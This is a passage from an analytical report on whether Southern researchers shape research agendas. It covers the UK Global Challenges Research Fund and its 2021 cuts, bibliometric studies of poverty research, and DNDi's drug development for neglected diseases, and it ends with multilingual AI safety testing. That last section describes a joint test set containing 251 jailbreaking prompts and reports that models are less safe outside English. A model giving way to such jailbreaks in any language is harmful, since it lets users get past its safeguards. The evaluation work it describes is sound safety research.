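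African researchers did not reject the fund's aims either. The University of Bristol's *Promoting Meaningful and Equitable Relationships?* (2020) reports that Tigist Grieve and Rafael Mitchell held workshops in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Britain and found a clear appetite for practical research on immediate local concerns. The fund said it wanted to pay for roughly this kind of research.

The government's final summary, *Accelerating impact* (2025), describes equitable partnerships as a "foundational strength" of the fund. It also acknowledges that financial rules required British institutions to hold the budgets. These statements are compatible if "equitable" refers to how colleagues treated each other, but harder to reconcile if it includes control over money.

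The summary lists 12,571 publications, and reports that researchers from low- and middle-income countries took part in 2,037 and were lead authors of 591. If those counts cover the same set of papers, Southern researchers contributed to about 16% of them. Izzi and colleagues had found a higher share in a smaller set of 1,318 papers, though more than half of those had no Southern co-author. They warn against using co-authorship to measure fairness, because journal articles may matter less to Southern partners than to British ones.

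### The cuts of 2021

In November 2020 the government decided to reduce aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income, citing the economic damage from Covid-19. On 11 March 2021 UKRI (2021) told researchers that it would have £125 million for aid-funded research in the coming financial year, £120 million less than it had already committed, a shortfall of about half. Times Higher Education's *UK’s cut to research funding from overseas aid hits 70 per cent* (2021) instead measured the cut against the previous year's allocation of £422 million. Vogel and colleagues put the cut at 70% of committed spending, which seems to mix up the two comparisons.

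UKRI stopped approving new grants. Times Higher Education also reported that UKRI expected to be unable to fund most existing grants beyond the amounts agreed up to 31 July. According to its *ODA review*, UKRI wrote on 31 March to the directors of the Hubs, programmes that had brought together hundreds of organisations, with three options: end the project, spread its spending differently over time, or make an exceptional case for a little more money. The directors had until 23 April to reply.

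Research Professional News' *Grant reprofiling and cancellations on cards* reported that UKRI planned to ask British universities how to spread the losses from the cuts across their projects. Southern partners could argue their case, but the institutions that held the grants had the formal choice. Dropping projects shapes a research agenda as much as starting them does, and the advances in peer review gave Southern researchers no vote on which projects to drop.

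By August, extra funding had reduced the final shortfall to just over £70 million, according to UKRI's *ODA Review Summary* (2021). UKRI offered direct grant holders in aid-eligible countries about half of their original budget for the year, which it described as a better settlement than British institutions received. The cuts still harmed many projects. Physics World reported that numerous grants would end midway, and quoted an open letter warning that the cuts would "obliterate the hard-won trust" of partners abroad. The University of Cape Town, one of the fund's two most frequent Southern partners, warned its staff in UCT News that some grants might shrink or end.

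Good partnership practice could not protect a project from this. A Hub whose members had written the proposal together depended on the British aid budget just as much as one whose proposal was written by a professor in London alone. Southern institutions with their own grants also depended on British aid. A second donor, or money from their own governments, would have helped more. A Southern AI safety group that relied on one foreign foundation would be in the same position.

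Some of the work outlasted its funding. *Accelerating impact* describes an ARUA project on youth unemployment that ended in 2022 but left an active network in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The fund closed in 2025, and British aid may fall further. Hill (2026), in *Little Britain or Great Britain?*, reports plans by Keir Starmer's outgoing government to cut the Foreign Office's aid spending by a third in real terms over three years. The GCRF's money came through a different ministry, but many of the same countries would lose aid.

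### The fund on the four tests

Frontier models have nothing to do with a project on fisheries, so uptake here means use by governments, businesses and aid organisations.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Unclear | Many British researchers took up development problems for the first time, but the evaluators did not establish which topics were new |
| Resources | Pass, with a severe interruption | The government committed £1.5 billion, then cut funding while projects were running |
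| Control | Mostly fail | Southern researchers had little say over themes; the ARUA programme, the Hubs and the medical board were partial exceptions |
| Uptake | Pass in some cases | Examples include fisheries rules in Kenya and weed-warning tools in India |

The finding on uptake relies mainly on the government's own summary, which covers selected successes. The finding on control is better supported, since Vogel and colleagues also concluded that Southern partners had a smaller role in setting the agenda than in selecting projects. That finding describes the fund in early 2021, and funders may have learned since then. The British Academy's *Funding Call Guidance Document*, which came out of a workshop before a conference in South Africa in February 2026, covers how to design a call as well as how to run one.

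Entry is the hardest to judge, because the evaluators measured fairness much more directly than changes of topic. Izzi and colleagues rated each project's fairness on a five-point scale, from "absent" to "exemplary". A project scored well if its team had paid attention to fairness before, during and after the research and had formal procedures for it, even if it studied exactly the question its British leader would have chosen alone. The check against national priorities comes closer to measuring entry, but a project on malaria in Uganda would pass it whether or not anyone in Uganda had suggested the subject.

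The evaluators had much of the data for a more direct answer. They used software to sort the fund's awards by topic and compared its mix of academic disciplines with that of UKRI's other research. They could also have compared the topics of projects that Southern researchers led or helped to design with the topics of projects that British researchers planned alone.

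## Poverty research: how topics differ with the authors' country

Several groups have sorted published papers by topic and by where the authors work. They find that researchers in the South write about somewhat different topics from those in the North, though it is much harder to determine why.

### Insiders and outsiders

*Insiders and Outsiders in Science*, a summary published in July 2026 by Cao, Zhang and colleagues, describes their study of more than 112,000 papers on poverty from 1900 to 2024. The researchers call authors insiders if they work in the country they study, and outsiders if they work elsewhere. The terms come from the sociologist Robert Merton, who asked whether you have to belong to a group to understand it. Insiders may know things that no visitor would notice, while outsiders may question what locals take for granted.

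Cao and colleagues compared the countries where each paper's authors work with the countries the paper is about, which gave them five patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | South African authors study South Africa | 51.5% |
| External | British authors study South Africa | 23.1% |
| Combined | South African and British authors study South Africa | 18.2% |
| Expanded | South African authors study several African countries, including their own | 7.2% together with the next pattern |
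| Partially overlapping | South African and British authors study South Africa and Kenya | See above |

The internal pattern includes researchers in rich countries who study poverty at home, such as Americans who write about Detroit. The 51.5% therefore does not show that Southern researchers write half of the work on Southern poverty.

Outsider-only work fell from 31.4% of papers in 2000 to 16.5% in 2023, while joint work by insiders and outsiders (the combined pattern) rose from 7.6% to 22.2%. Because both changes are about 15 points and the internal share hardly moved, foreign researchers who would once have written about Kenya by themselves probably now have a Kenyan co-author. Cao and colleagues welcome this as a move away from "parachute" studies, in which foreigners fly in, collect data and leave. But the figures don't distinguish a Kenyan co-author who proposed the question from one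 who only arranged the interviews.

Nearly 20,000 of the papers are about Africa. Cao and colleagues counted an author as an insider if they worked in the region the paper was about, such as Eastern Africa, so an economist in Nigeria writing about Kenya would count as an outsider. Insiders wrote only about 40% of these papers without outside co-authors. The United States and Britain supplied the most outsiders in every region. *Geodiversity of Research* (2023), a comparable study of research on hunger, found that many foreign co-authors worked in a neighbouring country or in one with even worse hunger than the country studied.

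African insiders were more likely to study finance, industry and local political history, including democracy and colonialism. Health services, newborn care and climate change were prominent topics in papers with outsiders. African funders mainly support insider-only work, while British, American and European funders, such as the Wellcome Trust and USAID, mostly fund studies that include outsiders. Papers with outsiders also get more citations and reach a more varied readership.

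Cao and colleagues worry that joint work may draw African researchers away from local questions and towards donors' interests. Their summary gives the direction of the differences in topic but not their size, so it is hard to say how much attention local questions have lost. Topics that foreign donors fund can also matter locally. Newborn health, for example, is presumably at least as important to African parents as it is to the Wellcome Trust.

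Of the joint papers on Africa, 46% have an African corresponding author. The corresponding author deals with the journal and is often a senior member of the team, so Cao and colleagues use the figure as a rough sign of who leads. They conclude that outsiders still steer about half of these partnerships. By the same measure, Africans lead nearly half, which is better than the British fund's record would suggest. But the figure is a weak measure of control over the topic. A team may choose its British member as corresponding author simply because that member's university has a deal with the publisher that covers the fee.

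### Do researchers study what the public worries about?

A difference in topics does not show that either side has chosen well. In *First-Hand Experience, Relevance, and Coverage in Development Economics Research*, Kassouf and Ronconi tried to judge the choices by comparing them with public opinion. They used Pew Research Center surveys from 2002 to 2018, which asked people how big a problem various issues were in their country. They scored each of 16 topics in 60 countries out of 100, counting "a very big problem" as 100, a moderately big problem as 30, a small problem as 10, and no problem as 0. They filled in 148 missing values with regional averages.

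They then searched 14 economics journals for papers published between 2002 and 2023 that mentioned both the country and the topic in the title, abstract or keywords. Of 14,355 papers, 5,133 were about the 39 low- and middle-income countries they examined most closely.

For each country they calculated a gap:

gap = ½ × Σ |r − p|

Here *r* is a topic's share of all public concern in the country, *p* is its share of the papers, and the sum runs over the 16 topics. The gap is 0 if the two sets of shares match exactly and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The average gap was 0.59. Publishing the same number of papers on every topic would have produced a gap of only about 0.15.

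That comparison probably makes economists' choice of topics look further from public concern than it is. Respondents could call every topic a very big problem, and many came close to doing so, so public concern is spread quite evenly across the topics. Any research community that specialises will therefore show a large gap. In Kenya, where the gap is 0.44, poverty and inequality account for 39% of the papers but only 8% of public concern, and that difference alone contributes 0.31 of the gap. Yet Kenyans gave poverty and inequality a score of 78, so economists were studying a problem that the public considered serious.

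Economists neglected some topics that worried Kenyans. Inflation was Kenyans' greatest worry, with a score of 92, and the search found five papers on it. Crime scored 83, and the search found one paper on it in 22 years. Some of the missing work may be in specialist journals that Kassouf and Ronconi did not search, such as those on monetary policy or criminology. They considered a similar objection, that other disciplines cover subjects like HIV, and replied that 12 of their 16 topics are primarily economic.

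Kassouf and Ronconi also asked whether Southern authors study public priorities more often. They counted a topic as a priority if at least half of a country's people considered it very important, and sorted authors by the location of their institutions. These are the shares of papers about priorities, with the figures that leave out China calculated from their country tables:

| Countries studied | Northern authors only | Joint | Southern authors only |
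|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, Latin America and Asia | 46% | 48% | 58% |
| The same, without China | 52% | 57% | 73% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| India | 58% | 77% | 93% |
| South Africa | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| Brazil | 72% | 74% | 65% |
| Ethiopia | 17% | 12% | 5% |

China distorts the overall result. No topic there passed the 50% mark, possibly because people were afraid to complain to pollsters, so all 669 papers on China count as missing the public's priorities. Without these papers, Southern authors' lead over Northern authors grows from 12 points to 21.

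Some of that lead comes from which countries people write about. For example, Southern authors write a lot about South Africa, where nearly any paper on the 16 topics is about a priority. If Northern authors had covered the same countries in the same proportions, their share of papers on priorities would have been about 58% instead of 52%. The remaining lead is roughly 15 points, nearly half of it from India. Northern authors have the higher share in Brazil and Ethiopia, but there are only 40 and 19 Southern-only papers on those countries. The tables contain a few small errors, such as counting 37 papers on priorities out of 35 papers on Mexico, but none is large enough to remove the overall difference.

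The joint papers matter most for anyone considering a partnership. In Sub-Saharan Africa they were no closer to public priorities than papers by Northern authors alone, but in India and South Africa they were much closer. Both countries have many established universities, which would fit Bradley's view that strong Southern organisations benefit most from collaboration, but two countries are too few to prove it.

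Kassouf and Ronconi are fellows of the Partnership for Economic Policy (PEP), a Southern-led research organisation. PEP supported their study and campaigns for Southern leadership in development research, but their tables are detailed enough for others to check. Public opinion is also only one guide to what researchers should study. People may not know which problems research could help to solve, and they may worry more about this year's prices than about slower changes.

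Officials might give yet another list of priorities. The Center for Global Development's *Is Research on Development Economics Serving Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2025) describes an informal survey of advisers to African leaders. Like the public, the advisers wanted research on jobs and the economy, but they also named energy, roads and tax collection, and did not mention HIV. Their priorities overlapped little with the topics of 38 papers on Africa in the five leading economics journals. Local researchers' priorities may be closer to those of officials than to those of the public. According to PEP, researchers who take part in government research are often aligned with the ruling party or with special interests.

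### Subordinate integration

Pablo Kreimer, an Argentine sociologist of science, gives a more troubling account of how joint work affects topics. What he calls "subordinate integration" can look like success, because a Southern laboratory that joins a prestigious international network gains money, training and publications in good journals. In return, it works on questions that the network's leaders have already chosen, and much of its work is technically demanding but routine. Its new prestige also gives it more say over research at home, where less well-connected groups often imitate it, so the network's agenda can spread to people who never joined.

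In *Equality in the Networks?*, Kreimer and Meyer give the example of Chagas disease. When they wrote, the disease affected 15 to 20 million people in Latin America. An insect that nests in the cracks of poor rural houses carries the parasite that causes it, and some patients develop a fatal chronic illness years after infection. A major international index lists 830 papers on the disease that Argentine scientists published between 1995 and 2005. Half were about the parasite, 23% about patients, 22% about the insect and 4% about how the disease spreads. The research groups were based outside the areas where people catch the disease.

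From the 1970s, molecular biologists hoped to make a vaccine, and in the 1990s they turned to drugs. Latin American biologists joined large American and European networks and brought them an organism that was unusually useful for basic research. But no new drug or vaccine had appeared since the 1970s. Kreimer and Meyer argue that the networks' priorities had separated the science from the people who needed it. Kreimer and collaborators call this kind of result "applicable knowledge not applied", according to Leiden Madtrics' *Analysing research funding flows in the Global South*.

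The Chagas case shows that the field is lopsided, but it is weaker evidence that foreign partners caused the imbalance. Argentina and Brazil had treated laboratory science as a way to fight Chagas since the 1950s, and 13 of the 20 laboratories in the project to sequence the parasite's genome were Latin American. Studying the parasite is also a sensible way to look for a drug. However useful that research was, drug companies had little reason to develop a medicine for patients who could not pay much. To show that the networks changed the agenda, Kreimer and Meyer would need to know what similar laboratories studied without foreign partners.

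Some Southern researchers report much better experiences. Ahmed, Burger and Mabugu interviewed 26 researchers for *Leading the Way*, another PEP study. Mariara reports in *Beyond a Seat at the Table*, an issue of PEP's newsletter, that some of them, particularly in parts of Asia, described long-standing, balanced partnerships based on trust. African interviewees were less happy. Mariara adds in *Levelling the playing field for North-South research collaborations* that African researchers felt left out of the analysis and described their inclusion as "window dressing". Some also complained that junior Northern colleagues got more senior roles than they did.

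The interviews show that Southern teams are not always subordinate. Even Kreimer and Meyer accept that a large network sometimes gives a Southern team more room for initiative. But a sample of 26 people is too small to establish that Asian partnerships are generally fairer than African ones. The reported findings are also mostly about roles, credit and budgets, so they don't show whether the fairer partnerships studied different questions from the others.

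### What else could explain the differences

Papers can show that topics correlate with the authors' country, but funding may explain the correlation. African funders mostly support insiders working alone and foreign funders mostly support joint work, so when researchers change partners, their funder often changes too. A Kenyan economist and a British colleague may both study newborn care because American health funders pay for it.

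Differences between disciplines could also produce the pattern. A trial of newborn care may need several hospitals, a laboratory and a large grant, all of which encourage researchers to find foreign partners, whereas a historian of colonial rule can work alone in an archive. If so, the topic determines whether researchers have a foreign partner, and adding one to the historian's project would not change its topic. Kassouf and Ronconi's study is less open to this objection because all the papers it covers come from economics journals, though economists who study inflation work differently from those who study schools.

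*Persistent Hierarchy in Contemporary International Collaboration* (Miao, Larivière and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that leadership matters. Miao and colleagues used more than three million internationally co-authored papers from 2008 to 2020, in all disciplines. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 64 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar numbers. Within each discipline, they then compared a country's joint papers with its domestic ones.

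The two sets differed most in countries with the least scientific capacity. They were more alike when a local researcher was first author, usually the person who did most of the work, or last author, usually the head of the team. When Miao and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers each country publishes, the difference between scientifically strong and weak countries shrank but did not disappear.

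This fits Kreimer's theory quite well, and comparing papers within disciplines weakens the objection about trials and archives. Funding could still explain some of the pattern, because a local scientist with a local grant may both lead the project and choose a local subject. Miao and colleagues adjusted for funding when they studied who gets to be first or last author, but not when they compared topics. In the authorship analysis, researchers from the scientifically weakest countries whose own country had helped to pay for the paper were still less likely to be last author than unfunded colleagues from the strongest countries.

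Journals can influence the topics of researchers who have no foreign partner. Arza and Colonna (2021), who also studied Chagas research, note that academic rewards favour topics defined internationally. An Argentine biologist may study the parasite's genes because a good journal will publish the results, whereas a paper on rural housing would do little for the biologist's career. Miao and colleagues found that even domestic papers around the world tend to resemble those of the leading scientific countries. People may therefore blame partnerships for a convergence that would have happened anyway.

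Research partners also choose each other. A researcher who already likes internationally popular topics will attract a foreign partner more easily, and the joint paper will then look as if the partner had changed the topic.

An author's institutional address is a poor guide to their experience. In the Center for Global Development's sample of 174 authors writing on Africa in leading journals, 5.2% worked at African institutions, but about 10.3% had been born in Africa or had taken their first degree there. Kassouf and Ronconi would count a Kenyan professor in Boston as a Northern author. It can also be difficult to tell which country a paper is about. *A bibliometric analysis and scoping study to identify English-language perspectives on slums* (2024) did this by hand from titles and abstracts, and warns that problems with the method significantly influence its results.

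### A study that could separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes better than another count of papers. It would have to record what researchers want to study before a funder or partner narrows the choice, and it should stay within one field. Kreimer (2022) gives good reasons for that restriction in *Constructivist Paradoxes Part 2*, warning against treating "the North" or "the periphery" as a single place, or science as a single activity.

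Suppose the field is health economics and the country is Kenya. The organisers would recruit economists of similar seniority in three groups: Kenyans working in Kenya, Kenyans working abroad, and foreigners who study Kenya. Each would write a one-page proposal for a real grant, with a lottery among the sound proposals to decide which ones get the money. The organisers would randomly vary two conditions:

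- who pays: a Kenyan research council or a British one
- what counts as success: an article in an international journal or a report that a Kenyan county government can use

Readers who did not know who wrote the proposals would sort them by topic and compare them with priorities that Kenyan patients, clinic staff and officials had listed beforehand. If topics changed with the funder in all three groups, money would be at least part of the cause. If they changed with the measure of success, academic rewards would matter. If Kenyans in Kenya chose differently from the other two groups under every condition, the most likely explanation would be that they live and work there. If Kenyans abroad chose the same topics as those in Kenya, upbringing would look more important than location.

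A second round would test the effect of partnership. The organisers would randomly assign some of the Kenyan economists to work alone and others to work with a foreign colleague, and in half of the pairs the Kenyan would have the final say over the topic. Comparing the new proposals with the first ones would show whether having a partner changes the research question and whether it matters who chooses the topic.

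By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need nearly 400 proposals in each group to detect a difference like the one between 48% and 58% in Kassouf and Ronconi's results. It would need about 90 in each group to detect a difference of 20 points. Kenya may not have enough health economists even for the smaller number, so the organisers might have to include several countries and analyse each separately.

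A cheaper study could use Britain's 2021 aid cuts, whose reasons were unrelated to the topics of particular projects. It could compare the later papers of Southern researchers who lost British grants with those of similar colleagues whose grants came from elsewhere. If the first group moved towards finance, industry or other local subjects, British funding had probably kept them from doing so earlier. Some would have left research altogether, though, leaving no later papers to compare.

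## Drugs for neglected diseases: a research body founded with Southern institutes

Chagas disease is one of several infections that drug companies have largely neglected. In 2003 six institutions, four of them in the South, founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit that develops medicines for such diseases. The founders justified it partly with a statistic called the 10/90 gap.

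### The 10/90 gap

The 10/90 gap is the claim that less than 10% of the world's health research money goes to the problems that cause 90% of its ill health. It grew out of a 1990 report by the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international group, but the report's figures were different. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Global Health in Transition* (1996), the Commission estimated that the world spent $30 billion on health research and that only 5% of it, $1.6 billion, went to the health problems of people in developing countries, which accounted for 93% of the years of potential life lost.

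The Commission also found that rich countries supplied $950 million of the $1.6 billion spent on research into poor countries' health problems, but transferred only $150 million of their share to developing countries. Almost half of the total paid for scientists in rich countries to work in their own countries.

The Global Forum for Health Research, a Geneva foundation, popularised the 10/90 version. *The 10/90 Report on Health Research 2003-2004* (Currat, de Francisco and colleagues, 2004) measured need in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. In the simplest version, dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. Malaria caused about 3% of the world's DALYs and received about $2.20 in research funding per DALY, compared with an average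 of $52 across all diseases.

Much medical research isn't aimed at a particular disease, so Currat and colleagues had to decide whom it benefits. They counted all of it as benefiting rich countries, because only 13 of the 1,233 drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical infections that mainly affect the poor. Leaving basic research out would have been just as reasonable, and would have made the measured gap between rich and poor countries smaller.

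*Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap* (Stevens, 2004), published by a free-market think tank in London, called the claim "factually incorrect". Cancer, heart disease and other non-communicable diseases made up more than 60% of the world's disease burden and killed more people in poorer countries than in rich ones, so research on them is not only for the rich. Stevens also argued that tropical diseases caused just 0.5% of deaths in the poor countries with the highest mortality, and that most other deaths there could be prevented with existing medicines and methods that did not reach people.

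The point about cancer and heart disease is good, and it makes the 10/90 figure a poor description of who benefits from research. The point about tropical diseases does less to weaken the case for DNDi. Stevens cited the World Health Organization (WHO) as accepting that three diseases, sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis and Chagas disease, were genuinely neglected, and DNDi has mainly concentrated on those three.

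The most thorough update covers papers instead of money. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (2025), Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues used a language model to match 8.6 million papers to diseases, then compared each disease category's share of papers with its share of DALYs. The mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

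Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the trend twice to find out why the mismatch had fallen. It fell almost exactly as it had in reality when they kept the mix of research as it was in 1999 and let only the disease burden change, but it did not fall at all when they kept the burden fixed and let the research change. Infectious diseases had declined while researchers went on studying much the same things. Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the mismatch to widen again by a third over the next two decades.

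Two decades of talk about the 10/90 gap therefore seem to have had little effect on medical research as a whole. But the study used only 16 broad disease categories, so it could not have detected more attention to a small field such as sleeping sickness. It also found that research can shift quickly. The category that includes Covid-19 rose from 3% of papers in 2019 to at least 12% in 2020, when the disease threatened rich countries as well as poor ones.

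### How DNDi chooses its work

The idea for DNDi came from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that set aside part of its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize money to look for a non-profit way of developing drugs. At the launch, MSF listed its partners as the Indian Council of Medical Research, the Kenya Medical Research Institute, Brazil's Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, Malaysia's health ministry and the Institut Pasteur in France. A WHO-based programme on tropical diseases took part as an observer, and DNDi now counts it as a seventh founder.

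The Southern founders were national institutions with their own scientists and direct access to their governments, which put them in a much stronger position than a university that joins someone else's grant. DNDi is a Swiss foundation in Geneva. Its board approves the yearly plan and budget and reviews the advice of an independent scientific committee.

DNDi chooses diseases based on how neglected they are as well as how much harm they do. Its mission covers needs that others are "unable or unwilling to address". According to van Beek and Alesandrini (2010), it began with sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis, Chagas disease and malaria. It later took on HIV in children, hepatitis C, dengue and several other diseases, and in 2015 it transferred its malaria work to another non-profit, the Medicines for Malaria Venture.

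After choosing a disease, drug developers usually write a target product profile, a list of the properties the new treatment must have. It typically covers who will take the medicine, how and for how long, which side effects are tolerable, and what it can cost. For sleeping sickness, DNDi wanted a medicine that patients could swallow and that remote clinics could store without a refrigerator. A nurse in a Congolese village will think of refrigeration, which a chemist in Geneva may overlook. The profile is therefore one of the best places to use local knowledge, since it rules out unsuitable compounds before anyone has spent much on them.

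Patients have less say than institutes. DNDi's advisory committee of patients and community groups in Latin America first met in September 2025. Violet Naanyu, a Kenyan researcher who represents patients on the board, says in DNDi's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that most clinical trials still treat communities as passive sources of data.

### Fexinidazole for sleeping sickness

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, can lead to coma and death without treatment. In the 1990s MSF's teams in Africa often had only melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in twenty. DNDi made the disease an early target largely because of the experience of these teams' doctors, who worked in African outbreaks for a European charity.

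In 2005 DNDi and the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute began searching through old compounds for one that would kill the parasite. The Swiss institute tested more than 800, according to *Fexinidazole for Human African Trypanosomiasis, the Fruit of a Successful Public-Private Partnership*, and fexinidazole was the most promising. The German company Hoechst, now part of Sanofi, had developed it, but work stopped in the 1980s.

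Safety tests of fexinidazole began in 2009 with African volunteers in France, and Sanofi joined the same year to help develop, make and distribute the drug. The main trial ran from 2012 to 2016 at ten sites in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the Central African Republic. It compared fexinidazole with NECT, which DNDi and its partners had introduced in 2009 as a combination of two older drugs. NECT was far safer than melarsoprol, but it involved infusions and was hard to use in remote places.

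The trial enrolled 394 patients in the late stage of the disease, and Research Features gives fexinidazole's success rate as 91.2%. NECT's was about 98%. It is a value judgement whether tablets that a village clinic can hand out are worth a somewhat lower cure rate, and people who know how many patients never reach a hospital are well placed to make it. Two further studies covered children and patients in the early stage. The three studies together enrolled 749 people, and finding them required screening more than two million.

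Sanofi, which donates the drug, applied to the European Medicines Agency in December 2017 under a procedure for medicines meant for use outside the European Union. According to DNDi, the procedure allowed the DRC, Uganda and the WHO to take part in the review. The agency gave a positive opinion in November 2018 and extended the opinion in 2023 to a rarer and faster form of the disease.

The full cost is hard to state because DNDi's accounts exclude any in-kind contributions from its partners. The drug also brought in money through a priority review voucher that came with its American approval. Drug companies will pay for such a voucher because it entitles the holder to a faster review of another medicine. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) values its share of the voucher at €39 million.

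Fexinidazole's successor, acoziborole, cures the more common form of the disease with a single dose of three tablets. DNDi developed it with Sanofi and the national control programmes of the DRC and Guinea, and the DRC registered it in the first half of 2026. Reported cases of the more common form fell from nearly 40,000 in the late 1990s to about 600 in 2024, though national screening and control programmes account for much of the decline.

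The NTD NGO Network's short profile *DNDi* counts 13 new treatments for six diseases, and acoziborole brings the total to 14. The total includes fexinidazole twice, once for each form of sleeping sickness. Most of the others are new combinations of existing drugs, or versions of them that are easier for children to take. These can matter a great deal to patients but are usually quicker and cheaper to develop than a new drug.

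### Who pays

Southern institutes helped found DNDi, but Northern donors pay for nearly all of it. Of the €921 million that donors have committed since 2003, Britain has provided €205 million, the Gates Foundation €142 million and MSF €99 million. The DRC's health ministry and a Brazilian public agency together account for less than €3 million, and the Congolese part came through a programme that the World Bank funded. In 2025 the Indian Council of Medical Research contributed €17,660 in cash.

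The Southern partners contribute more than their cash funding. Indian and Ethiopian research centres and Malaysia's health ministry also provide goods and services, and 81% of the staff who work on DNDi's projects at partner institutions are in low- and middle-income countries. But donors can end a project by withdrawing cash, a power that a trial site in Ethiopia lacks. In 2025 the Gates Foundation cut a grant for river blindness and related worm infections from $8.2 million to $2 million.

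Donors also increasingly decide how DNDi uses their money. They earmarked 56% of it in 2025, compared with 46% over DNDi's whole history. DNDi's total spending fell by 19% in 2025, and DNDi puts "donor exit" first among its main risks. Its largest donor is the British government, whose aid cuts interrupted the Global Challenges Research Fund.

DNDi also depends on companies. Fexinidazole and acoziborole both started in company collections, and DNDi reports that many large firms have since left infectious disease research. It tries to protect itself through contracts. For the hepatitis C drug ravidasvir, it obtained a non-exclusive licence and a promise of affordable prices from the Egyptian manufacturer, Pharco, which also agreed to share its production process.

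Low prices do not guarantee treatment, which was Stevens's main complaint about the debate. Only about 20% of people diagnosed with hepatitis C worldwide receive treatment, although some cures now cost a few hundred dollars.

### What changed the agenda

DNDi had Southern founders, a budget reserved for neglected diseases and a mission that ruled out most other work. Any of these might explain why the drugs were finally developed.

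Fexinidazole is good evidence for the reserved budget and the mission. The compound had existed for decades, and a large company had the means to develop it. By 2005 an organisation also existed that could spend its money only on neglected patients, so its staff had a reason to look for such compounds. Because their budget is reserved, they don't have to prove in every funding round that sleeping sickness deserves money more than cancer does. The mission has to be narrow for this to work. The British fund also had a reserved budget, but its remit was so broad that funders in Britain still chose most of the topics.

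The founders' nationality explains less about the work on sleeping sickness, since the DRC has had 61% of reported cases in the past five years and no Congolese institute was among the founders. Hepatitis C is better evidence of their influence, because it looks much more like a Southern government's own priority. Good drugs already existed, but they cost nearly $100,000 per patient in some countries, a particular problem for middle-income countries such as Malaysia. Malaysia's health ministry, one of the founders, sponsored a trial of ravidasvir with Thailand's health ministry. Malaysia approved the drug in 2021 for use with another antiviral, at $300 to $500 for a 12-week course.

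Even an organisation with a narrow mission can broaden its work. In 2025 DNDi spent €3.0 million on preparing for pandemics and €1.7 million on Chagas disease, one of its original targets. New viruses threaten poor countries too, but DNDi notes that donors have been shifting away from neglected diseases and towards health security.

The work probably started mainly because of the reserved budget and the mission, while Southern institutions made the trials possible and sometimes added a topic of their own. Comparing DNDi with similar non-profits would test this. According to DNDi, such organisations have together delivered more than 79 medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests since 2010. If those without Southern founders chose the same kinds of disease, DNDi's Southern founders mattered less than its funding.

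As with the British fund, uptake here means use outside AI, in this case by health services.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Pass | DNDi revived a drug that its maker had abandoned, and found new ones |
| Resources | Pass, but insecure | Donors have committed €921 million since 2003; spending fell by 19% in 2025 |
| Control | Partial | Southern institutes helped to found DNDi and led some work; Northern donors earmark over half the money |
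| Uptake | Pass | Health services use the treatments, though many patients still go without |

### Disease burden as a measure of need

Campaigners can use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to measure how neglected a disease is. The common unit lets a funder compare malaria in Kenya with heart disease in Canada and see that malaria gets less than a twentieth of the average spending per DALY. AI harms have no such unit yet, so there is no agreed way to weigh a wrongly refused welfare payment against a faked recording of a politician, or either against a small chance of losing control of a powerful system.

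An AI version of the DALY would help with the first two harms more than with the third, because DALYs measure damage that has already happened. Covid-19 had caused almost no damage by the end of 2019, so a funder who strictly followed the figures would have ignored it. Someone also has to decide how much worse one condition is than another before adding them up.

DNDi has always considered more than disease burden when choosing which diseases to work on. It chose sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis and Chagas disease because hardly anyone else was developing drugs for them. In the figures that Stevens used, these three diseases together killed 378 people a day, while respiratory infections killed nearly 11,000.

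## Testing AI models for safety in more languages

AI harms have no equivalent of the DALY, but researchers can measure how badly a model serves a particular language. They give the model the same requests in English and in Swahili, for example, and count the dangerous answers in each. Most safety research still concerns English, though government testers, companies and researchers in Africa and Asia have all tried to extend it to other languages. They have found fairly good evidence that many models are less safe in languages other than English. There is much less evidence that testing more languages has led anyone to look for different harms.

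### The safety institutes' joint tests

The main government effort comes from a network of AI safety institutes that began in 2024. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

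Kenya is the only Global South member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes, rather than Kenya, led the network's first joint test, a trial run on one model in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Kenya did more in the second test, which examined whether models stay safe across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work and eight other members took part. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) credits Japan and Britain, as well as Singapore, with leading it. The United States is on neither list.

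The institutes started from three existing collections of test prompts. One came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, another from Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the third from Meta. Together they supplied 699 prompts, some of them innocent, in five categories:

- jailbreaking, or attempts to make a model break its own rules (251 prompts)
- privacy (148)
- violations of intellectual property, such as plagiarism (100)
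- violent crime (100)
- non-violent crime, such as tax evasion (100)

People and software translated the prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Some teams used only part of the set. Canada's team used 248 prompts in Farsi and 148 in Cantonese, so the headline figure of more than 6,000 translated prompts seems to be based on a full set in every language.

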